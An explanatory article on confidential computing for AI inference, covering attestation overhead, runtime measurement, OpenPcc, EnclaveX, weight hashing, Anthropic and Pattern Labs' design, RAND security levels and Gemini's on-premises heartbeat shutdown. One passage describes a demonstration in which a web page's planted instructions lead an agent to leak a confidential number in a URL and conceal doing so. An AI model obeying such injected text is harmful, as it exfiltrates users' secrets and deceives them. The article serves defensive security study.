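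Protection slows training more than well-configured inference, because the GPUs exchange data constantly during training. On eight B200s, it made each training step 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, which uses only part of its network for each token. When Asad and Grunseid trained the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, which speeds up the calculations but not the communication, protection made each step 24% longer.

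Encrypting the link between the CPU and the GPU also makes a server slower to start. In one test, the link carried 3.5 gigabytes per second to the GPU with encryption and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes about 29 seconds instead of 2. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the confidential virtual machine, and an operator would have to add both times to the loading time after every restart.

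## Extending the proof to the AI program itself

In Nvidia's reference design, the guest image contains the inference server, so any change to the server changes the measurements and stops key release. Many services load their software in stages instead. The virtual machine starts from general-purpose firmware, boots an ordinary Linux system from disk, then loads the inference server, its libraries, its configuration and the weights. The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor placed in memory before the machine started. On Intel TDX, a read-only register called MRTD holds this measurement, which often covers only the firmware. An operator could keep the approved firmware, install an inference server that saves every prompt, and still present the expected launch measurement.

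Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes the same gap between what attestation covers at launch and what runs afterwards. Two research systems published in June 2026 are meant to extend the proof to the AI program. OpenPcc lets a user check a server before sending it a prompt, and EnclaveX releases keys to an individual program rather than to a whole virtual machine. Both build on older ways of measuring software that loads after launch.

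### Disk images, run-time registers and event logs

The simplest approach is to fix the contents of the whole disk in advance. Linux kernel documentation describes a tool for this, dm-verity, which builds a tree of hashes over a disk image. The documentation's example has 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 megabytes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 hashes. The hashes of the data fill 256 blocks, the hashes of those blocks fill two more, and one block at the top holds the hashes of those two. The hash of the top block, called the root hash, changes if anyone alters any part of the disk. If the root hash is on the kernel's command line and the attestation report covers the command line, the report covers every file in the image.

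The kernel normally checks each block whenever it reads it from the disk. The "check_at_most_once" option saves time by checking a data block only on the first read, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that it misses tampering while the disk is in use. That makes it a poor choice for a confidential virtual machine, because the host always controls the disk and could supply the approved block first and an altered one later.

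A fixed image cannot cover software that the machine downloads after it boots. To cover such software, TDX gives each virtual machine four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software can extend but not overwrite. Since Linux 6.16, programs can read and extend them as ordinary files, according to the kernel documentation. RTMR1 usually covers the kernel and RTMR2 the applications, while RTMR3 is free for other uses. Arm's confidential virtual machines have similar registers. AMD SEV-SNP has none, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes, so its developers can use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that runs inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the operating system.

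A register holds only one hash, and nobody can work out from it what the machine loaded, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each component and its measurement. In Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash a file before a program reads or runs it, add the file's path and hash to the log, and extend the register. The verifier receives the log with the attestation report. *TPMSpy* (2026) describes two checks for such logs: the entries must match known components, and replaying them must produce the register value that the hardware signed.

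The earlier toy function, r_new = (7r + m) mod 101, shows why the log needs no signature of its own. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads an inference server, a library and a configuration file, whose measurements are 20, 33 and 8.

- After the server: 7 × 0 + 20 = 20.
- After the library: 7 × 20 + 33 = 173, which leaves 72.
- After the configuration: 7 × 72 + 8 = 512, which leaves 7.

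The report contains the signed value 7. If the operator deletes the library from the log to hide a vulnerable version, the replay gives 7 × 20 + 8 = 148, which leaves 47 when divided by 101. The verifier rejects the log because 47 doesn't match the signed value.

A log allows more flexible policies than a single hash of the disk. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts any of several approved versions of a program and refuses library versions with known flaws. However, IMA logs only the files its policy selects, so the verifier has to check that policy too. Logging a file also does not stop it from running. A separate IMA feature blocks files with the wrong hash. Without that feature, a machine could obtain a key with a clean log and then load a malicious program, and the key broker would detect this only by requesting a new report.

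An attacker who takes over the kernel cannot remove old entries without breaking the replay, but can stop IMA from adding new ones. *PS-UIE* (2026) addresses this by moving the monitor and its log to a more privileged layer inside the virtual machine, so that Linux only passes the log on.

### OpenPcc checks the server before sending a prompt

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source framework for running language models on hardware that anyone can buy. The relying party is the user's client program, and the secret it releases is the prompt. OpenPcc does not cover a model owner's key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that OpenPcc's evaluation does not cover key release by the owner of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that adapts a model to a task.

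The server is a TDX virtual machine with one H100 GPU. When a client asks for proof, the server sends its CPU and GPU reports to Intel Trust Authority for composite attestation and receives one signed token, bound to the server's public key. A gateway passes the token and the public key to the client, and can reuse the token for later requests for up to five minutes.

The client checks Intel's signature on the token, compares the token's contents with its own policy, and checks that the token is bound to the public key. It then derives a shared secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange and encrypts the prompt with that key. The gateway forwards the ciphertext but cannot read it, so the gateway ran in an unprotected virtual machine during the tests.

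The prototype's policy is weaker than this design suggests. To detect a server that logs prompts, the paper's security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application code. But the client policy it describes checks only one measurement of the virtual machine's software, MRTD, which in the prototype covers the firmware. An operator could replace the serving program vLLM with a modified copy and still pass that check. A stricter client could also check the run-time registers, which are part of every TDX report. The policy also accepts machines that Intel reports as "OutOfDate", so a server that lacks recent security fixes can pass.

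The verifiable logs do not exist yet either. In the full design, the provider would publish its software, and an independent operator would sign a log of every measurement the provider had advertised. The client would refuse any measurement missing from that log, even if the attestation report was valid. The prototype boots from a Debian image without the reproducible build that the log requires. It also lacks the planned relay that would hide users' internet addresses from the gateway. *OpenPcc* lists all of this as future work, although its comparison with six other designs credits OpenPcc with reproducible builds and user anonymity.

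The speed measurements come from a working system that ran Llama-3 8B on vLLM. The client ran on the same host, so the results do not include the network delay between a user and a distant server.

| Stage | Median or typical time |
|---|---|
| Full attestation, including Intel's and Nvidia's services | 2,032 ms (3,305 ms from a cold start) |
| The client's three checks of the token | 1.53 ms |
| Diffie-Hellman exchange | 0.378 ms |
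| Deriving the encryption key | 0.007 ms |
| Encrypting 1 to 64 kilobytes | 0.001–0.011 ms |

Attestation takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one token. If N requests use the same token, the average cost of attestation per request in milliseconds is:

c(N) = 2,032 / N + 1.53

Attestation adds 21.9 milliseconds to each request when an attestation token is used for 100 requests, and 3.6 milliseconds when it is used for 1,000. The test server produced 88 text tokens per second for a single user, or about 41 answers a minute at 128 text tokens each. At that rate, attestation adds about 51 milliseconds per request if the gateway renews the attestation token every minute, and about 11 if it does so every five minutes. Reusing an attestation token for longer also means that the client relies on older evidence.

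The tests also compared the complete system with an unprotected server that used the same gateway, over 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The time to the first token rose by a median of 6.7%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, and the largest jobs had increases below 1%. The speed of generating the rest of the answer fell by a median of 3.8%. These figures include the slowdown from the protected hardware, which can't be separated out because no test ran TDX and the GPU's confidential mode without OpenPcc's software.

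### EnclaveX gives keys to one program

Even in a fully measured virtual machine, a Kubernetes administrator who should not see the data can open a shell in a container. That shell runs inside the protected memory, where the processor's encryption no longer helps. Confidential Containers block this with a runtime policy. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the administrator can get in, and describes a system that gives decryption keys only to an approved program.

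Their key broker is the Configuration and Attestation Service (CAS), which runs in its own TEE. The release of a key takes five steps.

1. The owner of the model or data attests the CAS and uploads a policy that lists the permitted measurements and the secrets that each program may receive.
2. The virtual machine boots and measures its kernel, including a custom EnclaveX module. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU.
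3. The CAS checks the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU. If they pass, it sends the module a signing key and marks the machine as attested, so a second copy cannot claim the same identity.
4. The module hashes the AI program and signs the hash.
5. The CAS compares the signed hash with the policy and sends the program its configuration and decryption keys.

An administrator who opens a shell in the machine can start other programs, but their hashes do not match the policy, so the CAS gives them nothing. He could still try to read the keys from the approved program's memory. EnclaveX therefore disables the kernel functions that copy memory to a file.

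This protection depends on the virtual machine's kernel. The chip signs the report on the virtual machine, but the kernel module signs the program's hash with a key held in software. An administrator who found a flaw in the kernel might copy that key and use it to sign any hash. The version Schambach and colleagues tested also adds no memory encryption of its own, so the processor does not isolate the program from the administrator. Some earlier systems used AMD's hardware privilege levels to provide this isolation. EnclaveX avoids them so it can also work on Intel and Arm chips, though the published tests cover only Intel. Those tests measure speed and do not include an attempt by an administrator to extract a key.

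Attesting the virtual machine and an H200 GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and attesting the program added 0.015 seconds, or 1.3%. The added time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.151 seconds, ten times its average. It would probably be longer for a real AI service, because the test program only returned the value 0, and an inference server with its libraries takes longer to hash. The researchers also installed the signing key by hand, although in normal use the module would request it after the virtual machine had passed attestation. They skipped Intel's standard signature check, which their pre-production server could not pass, and some GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise.

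Schambach and colleagues found that EnclaveX itself did not measurably slow inference, since it does little once the program has its keys. The protected hardware slowed inference much more. With Llama-3.1-8B and 128-token prompts and answers, confidential mode cut throughput by 62.8% for one request at a time and by 35.0% for batches of 64. OpenPcc lost far less throughput on a model of similar size, but the two tests used different GPUs, serving programs and number formats. EnclaveX's test stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, which shortens each step of the calculation, so a fixed delay in moving data takes up a larger share of the total time.

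### Tying the weights to the report

A measured inference server can still load the wrong model. An owner who encrypts the weights with an authenticated cipher has some protection, because an altered file will not decrypt. A user or auditor without the key needs another way to identify the model, and a hash of the weights provides one. The server can compute this hash after loading the weights into protected memory and include it in the value that ties the report to the server's public key:

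d = H(nonce || public key || H(weights))

A verifier that knows the expected weight hash can check the model and the public key together. Software can also extend a run-time register with the weight hash, which then appears in the event log.

Another option is to put the weights' expected hash in the measured software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CORDE that downloads the weights separately. Its container image lists the expected hashes of the weights, configuration and tokenizer. A loader in the image checks all three and lets vLLM start only if they match. A user who verifies the image therefore knows which model it will accept, and the attestation report does not need a separate field for the weights.

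Hashing a large model takes much longer than signing the result. In *PAL*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built a prototype on TDX and an H100 that attests the model, the prompt and the answer together. Answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds, compared with 15 without the proof. Hashing the inputs and outputs, mostly the 15 gigabytes of weights, took 27 of the 43 seconds, and attestation took less than one. At the same speed, hashing 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 15 minutes, although a server could hash parts of the file in parallel. In a session of 50 prompts, hashing took only 11% of the total time because the server hashed the weights once. *KNOX* (2026) and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also hash the weights once and reuse the hash for later answers.

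The server must hash the same copy that it uses. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. Training data carries the same risk, since it is often too large for protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each training record as the program reads it and combine the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order.

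A weight hash identifies one exact set of files. Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision gives it a new hash, even if its answers barely change. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes compressing the model inside a TEE and publishing an attestation that links the old hash to the new one. Adapters change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, so they need their own hash or must be hashed together with the base weights.

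Anyone can download an open model's weights and compute the expected hash, but users of a secret model have to accept the hash its developer publishes. That hash lets users notice if the developer switches models without telling them, though like any measurement, it does not reveal how the model behaves.

### What changes after the model has loaded

The methods above measure files as they load. Like a launch measurement, they don't detect an attacker who takes over the inference server in memory, because the attacker can do this without opening a new file that would appear in the event log. EnclaveX has the same limit if it measures a program only before releasing its keys.

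Prompts differ from software because nobody can list the acceptable ones in advance. A server can hash each prompt and answer and have the chip sign the hashes, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do. The signed hashes later prove which model produced which answer, but the verifier has no reference value for judging a new prompt before the model processes it.

AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with outside tools, add more unmeasured components. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent may depend on a model, an adapter, tools and other agents from different companies, while ordinary attestation covers a single virtual machine image. Their prototype, Omega, measures the agent, the model and the adapters separately and combines the results into one identity for the agent. It also checks each tool call against a policy and records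 it in a log that exposes tampering. If an outside tool runs on a server without attestation, the log can show what the agent sent and received but not what the tool did with the data.

Documents that an agent retrieves can redirect it even when all its software is unmodified. In a demonstration with invented data, Shiina and colleagues ran an agent that used Qwen3-32B in a confidential virtual machine with an H100. They gave it a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to anyone, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to open a second web address with the reference number added to it, and not to mention doing so. The agent complied, and its answer gave only the opening hours. Measuring the server or the weights would not have exposed the leak, because both were working as built.

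CORDE makes this kind of leak visible to the user but does not prevent it. Before any data leaves the protected machine, the software must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that a separate TEE holds and the user can read later. In the demonstration, the log contained the full outgoing address, including the reference number. Keeping these records added 0.44% to the time agents took on AppWorld, a benchmark in which they frequently call outside applications.

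## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for confidential inference

OpenPcc protects users' prompts, and EnclaveX protects the keys of model and dataset owners. A commercial AI service usually needs to protect both, often on a third company's servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a general design for such a service and the main risks in building it, but includes no prototype or measurements. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company since renamed Irregular.

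### Three parties and two secrets

The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) from everyone else. The data owner, usually the user, wants to hide prompts and answers from everyone else, including the model owner. The service provider supplies the servers and wants to assure the other two that it can't read their secrets. Nvidia points out that the provider also worries that a customer's program might attack the host. If a bank uses Claude on hardware that Anthropic rents, the bank is the data owner, Anthropic is the model owner, and the cloud company is the service provider.

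Weights and prompts need separate data paths because they arrive differently and belong to different parties. The model owner can encrypt the weights once, leave the file in storage, and let each server load it at startup. Prompts arrive continuously from many users, and each answer must go back encrypted to the user who sent the prompt. The service may also use cached prompts or retrieved documents, which need the same protection. The model owner decides which machines may decrypt the weights, but if users relied on that decision to protect their prompts, they would be trusting the model owner with those prompts.

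A service can protect the model weights or users' prompts without protecting both. For example, if the cloud company decrypts users' connections at its own front end and forwards the prompts unencrypted to the TEE, it can read the prompts but not the weights.

Both paths end in the same program, which must read both secrets to compute an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to audit its source code. A data owner who can't audit the code has to trust the model owner.

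### Which key goes where

On each server, the service provider's ordinary software fetches the encrypted weights, starts the TEE and relays its messages. The TEE contains a loader, a program that decrypts the weights, loads the model and runs it. Like any starting image, the loader contains no secrets. The same loader can run many models, so the owner may rarely need to change it or approve a new measurement.

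The design encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts that data key with a second key that stays inside the key broker. To start the model, the loader sends the broker the encrypted data key and an attestation report containing a fresh public key. The broker verifies the report, decrypts the data key, and re-encrypts it with the loader's public key. For prompts, the user's device can act as the relying party, as in OpenPcc.

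| Part of the design | Key | Who gets it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference service: weights | Data key for the weights | The loader in the TEE | The broker verifies the loader's attestation report |
| Inference service: prompts | Key for the user's prompt | The loader in the TEE | The user's device, or the user's own key broker, verifies the report |
| Model provisioning | Key that encrypts the data key | Nobody outside the broker | The broker's policy determines who may have a data key decrypted |
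| Build environment | Signing key for approved code, if the design uses one | Nobody outside the signing service | Reviewers approve the code before the service signs it |

Model provisioning, the step that encrypts the model for storage, also requires choosing where the key broker runs. The cloud company's key-management service is the easiest to connect to a TEE. But an attacker who steals the model owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights and edit the policy to allow himself to decrypt them. The cloud company itself could also bypass the policy.

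A broker on the model owner's machine avoids both problems, but the owner must secure an internet connection to it and write software that validates attestation reports correctly. Running the broker inside the TEE keeps the key there permanently, but some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the owner may have to keep one running at all times with the key in its encrypted memory.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights. They also note that ordinary training leaves readable weights outside any TEE before provisioning begins. The owner can destroy those copies afterwards or train the model inside a TEE.

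### Native and bridged accelerators

Large models run on accelerators, such as GPUs, which are separate from the CPU. The design can use an accelerator with its own TEE features ("native support") or connect an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE ("bridging").

| Arrangement | Path of the secret data | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Native, accelerator only | The CPU forwards encrypted data, which only the accelerator can decrypt | The accelerator, its firmware and the code it runs |
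| Native, with a CPU TEE | The CPU's TEE decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator | The above, plus the CPU, its firmware and the software in its TEE |
| Bridged, with restricted access | The CPU's TEE sends unencrypted data to an accelerator that only it may use | The CPU's TEE, the accelerator, the connection between them, and the CPU feature or hypervisor that keeps others out |
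| Bridged, with a whole virtual machine as the TEE | The virtual machine sends unencrypted data to its accelerator | The CPU's protection, the accelerator, the connection, and the virtual machine's entire operating system |

Nvidia's reference design is native but also needs a CPU TEE to protect the GPU driver. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want the accelerator to control its own memory and check its own code. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's TEE for both, and point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base.

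Even with the CPU removed, a hostile host can still choose which operations the accelerator runs. It might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to copy data out. Ascend-CC's firmware therefore also checks the order of operations. Another approach is to merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of these programs leaks data.

Bridging works with more kinds of accelerator, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is "not airtight." The data cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and the accelerator still needs some way to isolate its memory and disable debugging.

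Anthropic chose a form of bridging for its own system because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small loader in a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the inference server. To that server, the loader looks like an accelerator. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and the signature is meant to show that several engineers reviewed the code. A TPM measures the loader's startup, and a key server releases decryption keys only after checking the measurements.

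This arrangement protects the weights from an attacker who takes over the large, frequently changing part of the inference server, but not from the cloud providers, which Anthropic relies on to secure the hypervisor and the building. Prompts are also exposed on Anthropic's API server, which decrypts each one, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on, so that server needs equally strong protection.

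### Systemic and introduced risks

In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the other two as possible attackers. The aim, taken from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, is to make reading the TEE's contents too costly or impractical to be worthwhile.

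Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks by their source. Systemic risks come from the components on which every such service relies:

- A flaw in a processor could leak memory through its cache, or an intruder could read the memory chips directly.
- An attacker could turn an accelerator's debugging features back on and inspect its memory.
- A thief could copy an attestation key.

The service's builders cannot remove these flaws themselves, but they can install patches quickly and, for the most dangerous models, employ experts to search for unknown flaws.

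Introduced risks come from the way the builders design or configure the service:

- The broker might release keys to a TEE running in debug mode.
- Too many employees might have permission to edit the key-release policy.
- The broker might still approve an old loader with a known flaw. An attacker could start that version, obtain the key through a valid attestation, and then exploit the flaw.

The size of AI models also makes owners more likely to encrypt too much data with one key. Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt. A large set of weights can use up much of that limit, and an owner who encrypts many models with the same key could exceed it. AES-GCM also limits each message to about 69 gigabytes, so a 500-gigabyte file must be split into at least eight messages.

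### How a compromised build passes attestation

Developers turn source code into a loader image by compiling it, putting it in a container, and packaging the container for the TEE. An attacker who controls any of these steps can add malicious code that isn't in the source.

Suppose engineers have reviewed the loader's source and found it safe. An honest build would produce image A, but an attacker has taken over the build server and makes it produce image B, which sends the weights to him. The developer doesn't notice and registers the hash of B as the reference value r. When a server starts image B, the chip correctly reports the measurement m:

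m = H(B) = r

If an attacker changes the server image before it is approved, attestation will succeed even though the hardware works correctly. The measurement matches the approved image, the signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so the broker sends the key to a program that steals the weights.

A reproducible build can expose this attack. If another party builds the same source on its own machine and gets H(A), the mismatch shows that something is wrong. Every step, including packaging, must be reproducible. The comparison would still miss an attack if both parties used the same compromised compiler or library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk about SGX that showed developers downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

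The parties need to check that the compiled loader matches its source even if nobody has broken into the build server. A model owner who builds the loader alone could hide a function in it that records users' prompts, and a service provider who builds it alone could hide one that copies the model owner's weights. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source.

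Signed code has a similar weakness. A policy can accept any image with an approved signature instead of listing each permitted hash, which makes updates easier. But an attacker who controls the signing service can then approve any program. In Anthropic's system, the measured loader accepts further programs based on their signatures, so a malicious program with a valid signature could reach the decrypted weights without changing the loader's measurement.

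### RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5

How much of this protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, based partly on interviews with security and AI experts. A system at security level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply these levels to models with dangerous capabilities.

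At SL4, RAND wants developers to use TEEs where available, under three conditions:

1. The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there.
3. The TEE must run only specified, audited and signed code, which may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

Commercial hardware does not fully meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs lacked physical protection, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial threat models still excluded physical attacks.

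The second condition rules out an ordinary key broker, which holds the key outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires running the broker inside the TEE. The model owner would then need to attest that TEE before sending it the weights, since no key would arrive later.

RAND treats TEEs as one protection among several. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It also requires hardware to limit how much data can leave the protected servers in a year, for example to 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, the servers could send about 400 tokens per second in total, far too few for a large public service. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether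 such limits were useful or practical.

For SL5, RAND describes a device that would hold the weights permanently, much as a hardware security module holds a bank's signing keys. It would run inference and limited fine-tuning, and its hardware would have no function for exporting the weights. A tamperproof enclosure would protect it from physical attack. RAND specifies "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for the enclosure, although that standard has only four levels. The alternative is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, which would not suit a public service.

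RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged SL5 impossible at the time. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The paper recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response rather than general use.

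Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard requires each accelerator to have its own root of trust and to support remote attestation. It extends tamper protection to the computing cores and memory, where the weights must be readable during a calculation. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach them during chip design.

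### What laboratories have put into use

In June 2025, Anthropic was building a system on this design, but described the work as early and made no promises about future products. Its later Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that Anthropic built a prototype, running on production inference, that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights, and that it began to sign all its internal token traffic. These measures can reveal that someone has replaced the model or altered its output, but they do not hide prompts or weights. In October 2026, as it expanded its own data centres, Anthropic added goals for their physical security, which the 2025 system had left to its compute providers.

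Anthropic's newest privacy product protects stored logs rather than the computation. The company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, because some misuse can be seen only across many sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), business customers can now keep these records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, though Anthropic's software still scans them for misuse. None of these announcements describes a key server that releases Claude's weights only to attested machines, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2025 design is in use.

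Other companies have gone further in protecting prompts. Cohere's customers, for example, can already attest its servers before sending prompts. Bloomberg's Metz reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that OpenAI was alpha testing "private inference," which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI itself while its models process them.

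In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard for controlling access to model weights. A model's builder signs the conditions under which a server may decrypt the weights, and can withdraw access if those conditions change. OPAQUE says it ran this process on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the 91 cases in the public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a builder who passes them all still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

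## Gemini on customers' own servers

Google sells a service that runs its Gemini models on a server in the customer's own building. The service is part of Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), which runs Google's cloud software on machines outside Google's data centres. It suits organisations that must keep their data on their premises. Open-source models used to be their only option, according to Shirodkar (2025) in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Google's announcement that Gemini would come to GDC.

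The connected version of the service is permanently connected to Google. It runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines, which Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says protect both the model weights and the prompts. As in Nvidia's reference design, the model owner does not trust the party that holds the machine. But Google also supplies, installs and manages the software around the model. The customer buys, installs and maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

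### From the order to the first prompt

The service runs only on a Dell XE9680 server with two Intel Xeon processors, two terabytes of memory and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, so Google needs reference values for only one type of machine. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* describes what happens before the server can answer a prompt.

1. The customer buys and installs the server, then subscribes to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service.
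2. The customer sends Google the server's service tag, the security identifiers of its data drives, and the keys that give access to the Intel subscription.
3. The customer starts the server under ordinary Linux and runs Google's hardware validation program, which takes up to 15 minutes. The results go to Google.
4. A Google technician visits, replaces Linux with Google's software and configures it.
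5. The customer creates an endpoint, the local address to which its staff send prompts.

The service tag and the validation results are weaker evidence than an attestation report. A service tag is only a serial number, and the validation program runs on an operating system that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could alter the results. Registration still ties each deployment to a known machine and customer. The technician's visit lets Google install the software, but the customer keeps the server afterwards.

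Intel's service supplies the certificates that link the processor's attestation key to Intel's root of trust. Google's pages mention both SGX and TDX because an SGX enclave signs the reports of TDX virtual machines. The customer's firewall must let the server reach both Intel's attestation address and Google's attestation service.

Google's setup instructions describe attestation only for the Intel processor. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that GDC also supports confidential computing on GPUs, but a key broker would need attestation reports from the GPUs to verify that this protection was on. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, whose GPUs do not encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, which would expose part of the computation if Google splits the model across several of them.

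### Why one successful check is not enough

An attestation report describes a machine at one moment, but a server that passes might run for months. During that time, researchers might find a security flaw in its firmware, Intel might revoke its certificate, or the customer might stop paying.

A key broker cannot recall a key it has released. The server needs the key only once, to decrypt the weights, and then keeps the decrypted weights in protected memory. If the broker only refuses later requests for the key, the server can keep answering prompts until someone restarts it.

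One solution is to make the server's permission to run expire unless the model owner keeps renewing it. The server then has to stop when renewal fails, even if nobody can reach it to shut it down. Each renewal can include a new attestation report with a new nonce. The launch measurements will be the same as before, but the verifier's information may have changed. For example, a firmware version that was acceptable at the last renewal can fail at the next one because Intel has since published a fix.

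Google uses a heartbeat, a repeated signal between the customer's server and Google. According to Google Cloud, the remote attestation service sets up the heartbeat and needs an uninterrupted internet connection. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google does not publish how often the heartbeat occurs or whether each one includes a full attestation report.

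### A connection lost for 31 minutes

Suppose that a builder cuts the customer's internet cable just after a successful heartbeat.

| Minutes without a heartbeat | State of the service |
|---|---|
| 0 | The virtual machines still hold the weights and answer prompts over the local network. |
| 29 | The service is still running. If the connection returns now, nothing stops, and the next interruption starts again from 0. |
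| 31 | The limit has passed and the virtual machines shut down. Staff get no answers until the heartbeat returns. |

The same rule limits how long a server can run after Google decides to cut it off. If the last heartbeat was at minute s, and Google stops answering from minute t, the time left is:

s + 30 − t

If the last heartbeat was at minute 0 and the decision comes at minute 12, the server has 18 minutes left, and it can never have more than 30. Google manages the software, so it could presumably send a command to stop the virtual machines sooner, but the timer works even if the server's owner blocks such commands.

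The timer needs a clock that the customer cannot slow down. The server fetches the time from Google's time servers over the local network, which the customer controls along with the host's hardware. If the timer relied on the fetched time, a customer who could falsify it might make a 30-minute timer run for a day. A timer that counts the processor's own ticks inside the virtual machine would be harder to manipulate. Google does not say which kind it uses.

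The length of connection failures matters more to the customer than their number. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. The service keeps running if that downtime is split into ten-minute breaks, but one long break would stop it for about 8.3 hours, plus the time it takes to restart.

### What the shutdown cannot undo

The shutdown limits how long someone can use the model without Google's consent. If a customer disconnects the server to keep using the model after the contract is cancelled, the model stops within about half an hour. A thief who unplugs the server and takes it has even less time, because memory loses its contents soon after it loses power. In both cases the drives should hold only encrypted weights, which are useless without a new key.

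The shutdown cannot retrieve anything that has already left protected memory. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so an attacker who has read it once can easily keep a copy. Readable weights are much larger, but half an hour is enough time to copy them. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model the service supports. If a model's weights took up 500 gigabytes, one of the server's main network ports, which each carry 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, could transfer them in 40 seconds.

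An intruder working over the internet might be slower. Google requires an upload speed of only 100 megabits per second, at which the same file would take about 11 hours. But the heartbeat, which reveals when a server has gone silent, would not interrupt the theft. This intruder needs the connection to stay up, and a careful one would leave the server running normally.

Repeated attestation might not expose an intruder who had taken over a program in memory or copied the server's attestation key. If Google learned of a theft, it could encrypt its next model with a new key, but the thief would still have the old model.

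### What each side gains and gives up

The customer gets a proprietary model without having to build or maintain the software, and prompts and answers stay on the local network. But the customer depends on the continued cooperation of Google, Intel and its internet provider. Each deployment is a single machine, so no second server can take over if it fails unless the customer orders another deployment.

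Google's promise that data stay on site is also hard for the customer to check. The attestation Google describes lets Google verify what the customer's server is running, but it does not show the customer what Google's software does with prompts. The isolation that hides the weights from the customer's administrators also hides the software's activity. The administrators can use a firewall to restrict where traffic goes and record its volume, but they cannot tell whether an encrypted message is a routine status signal or contains a prompt.

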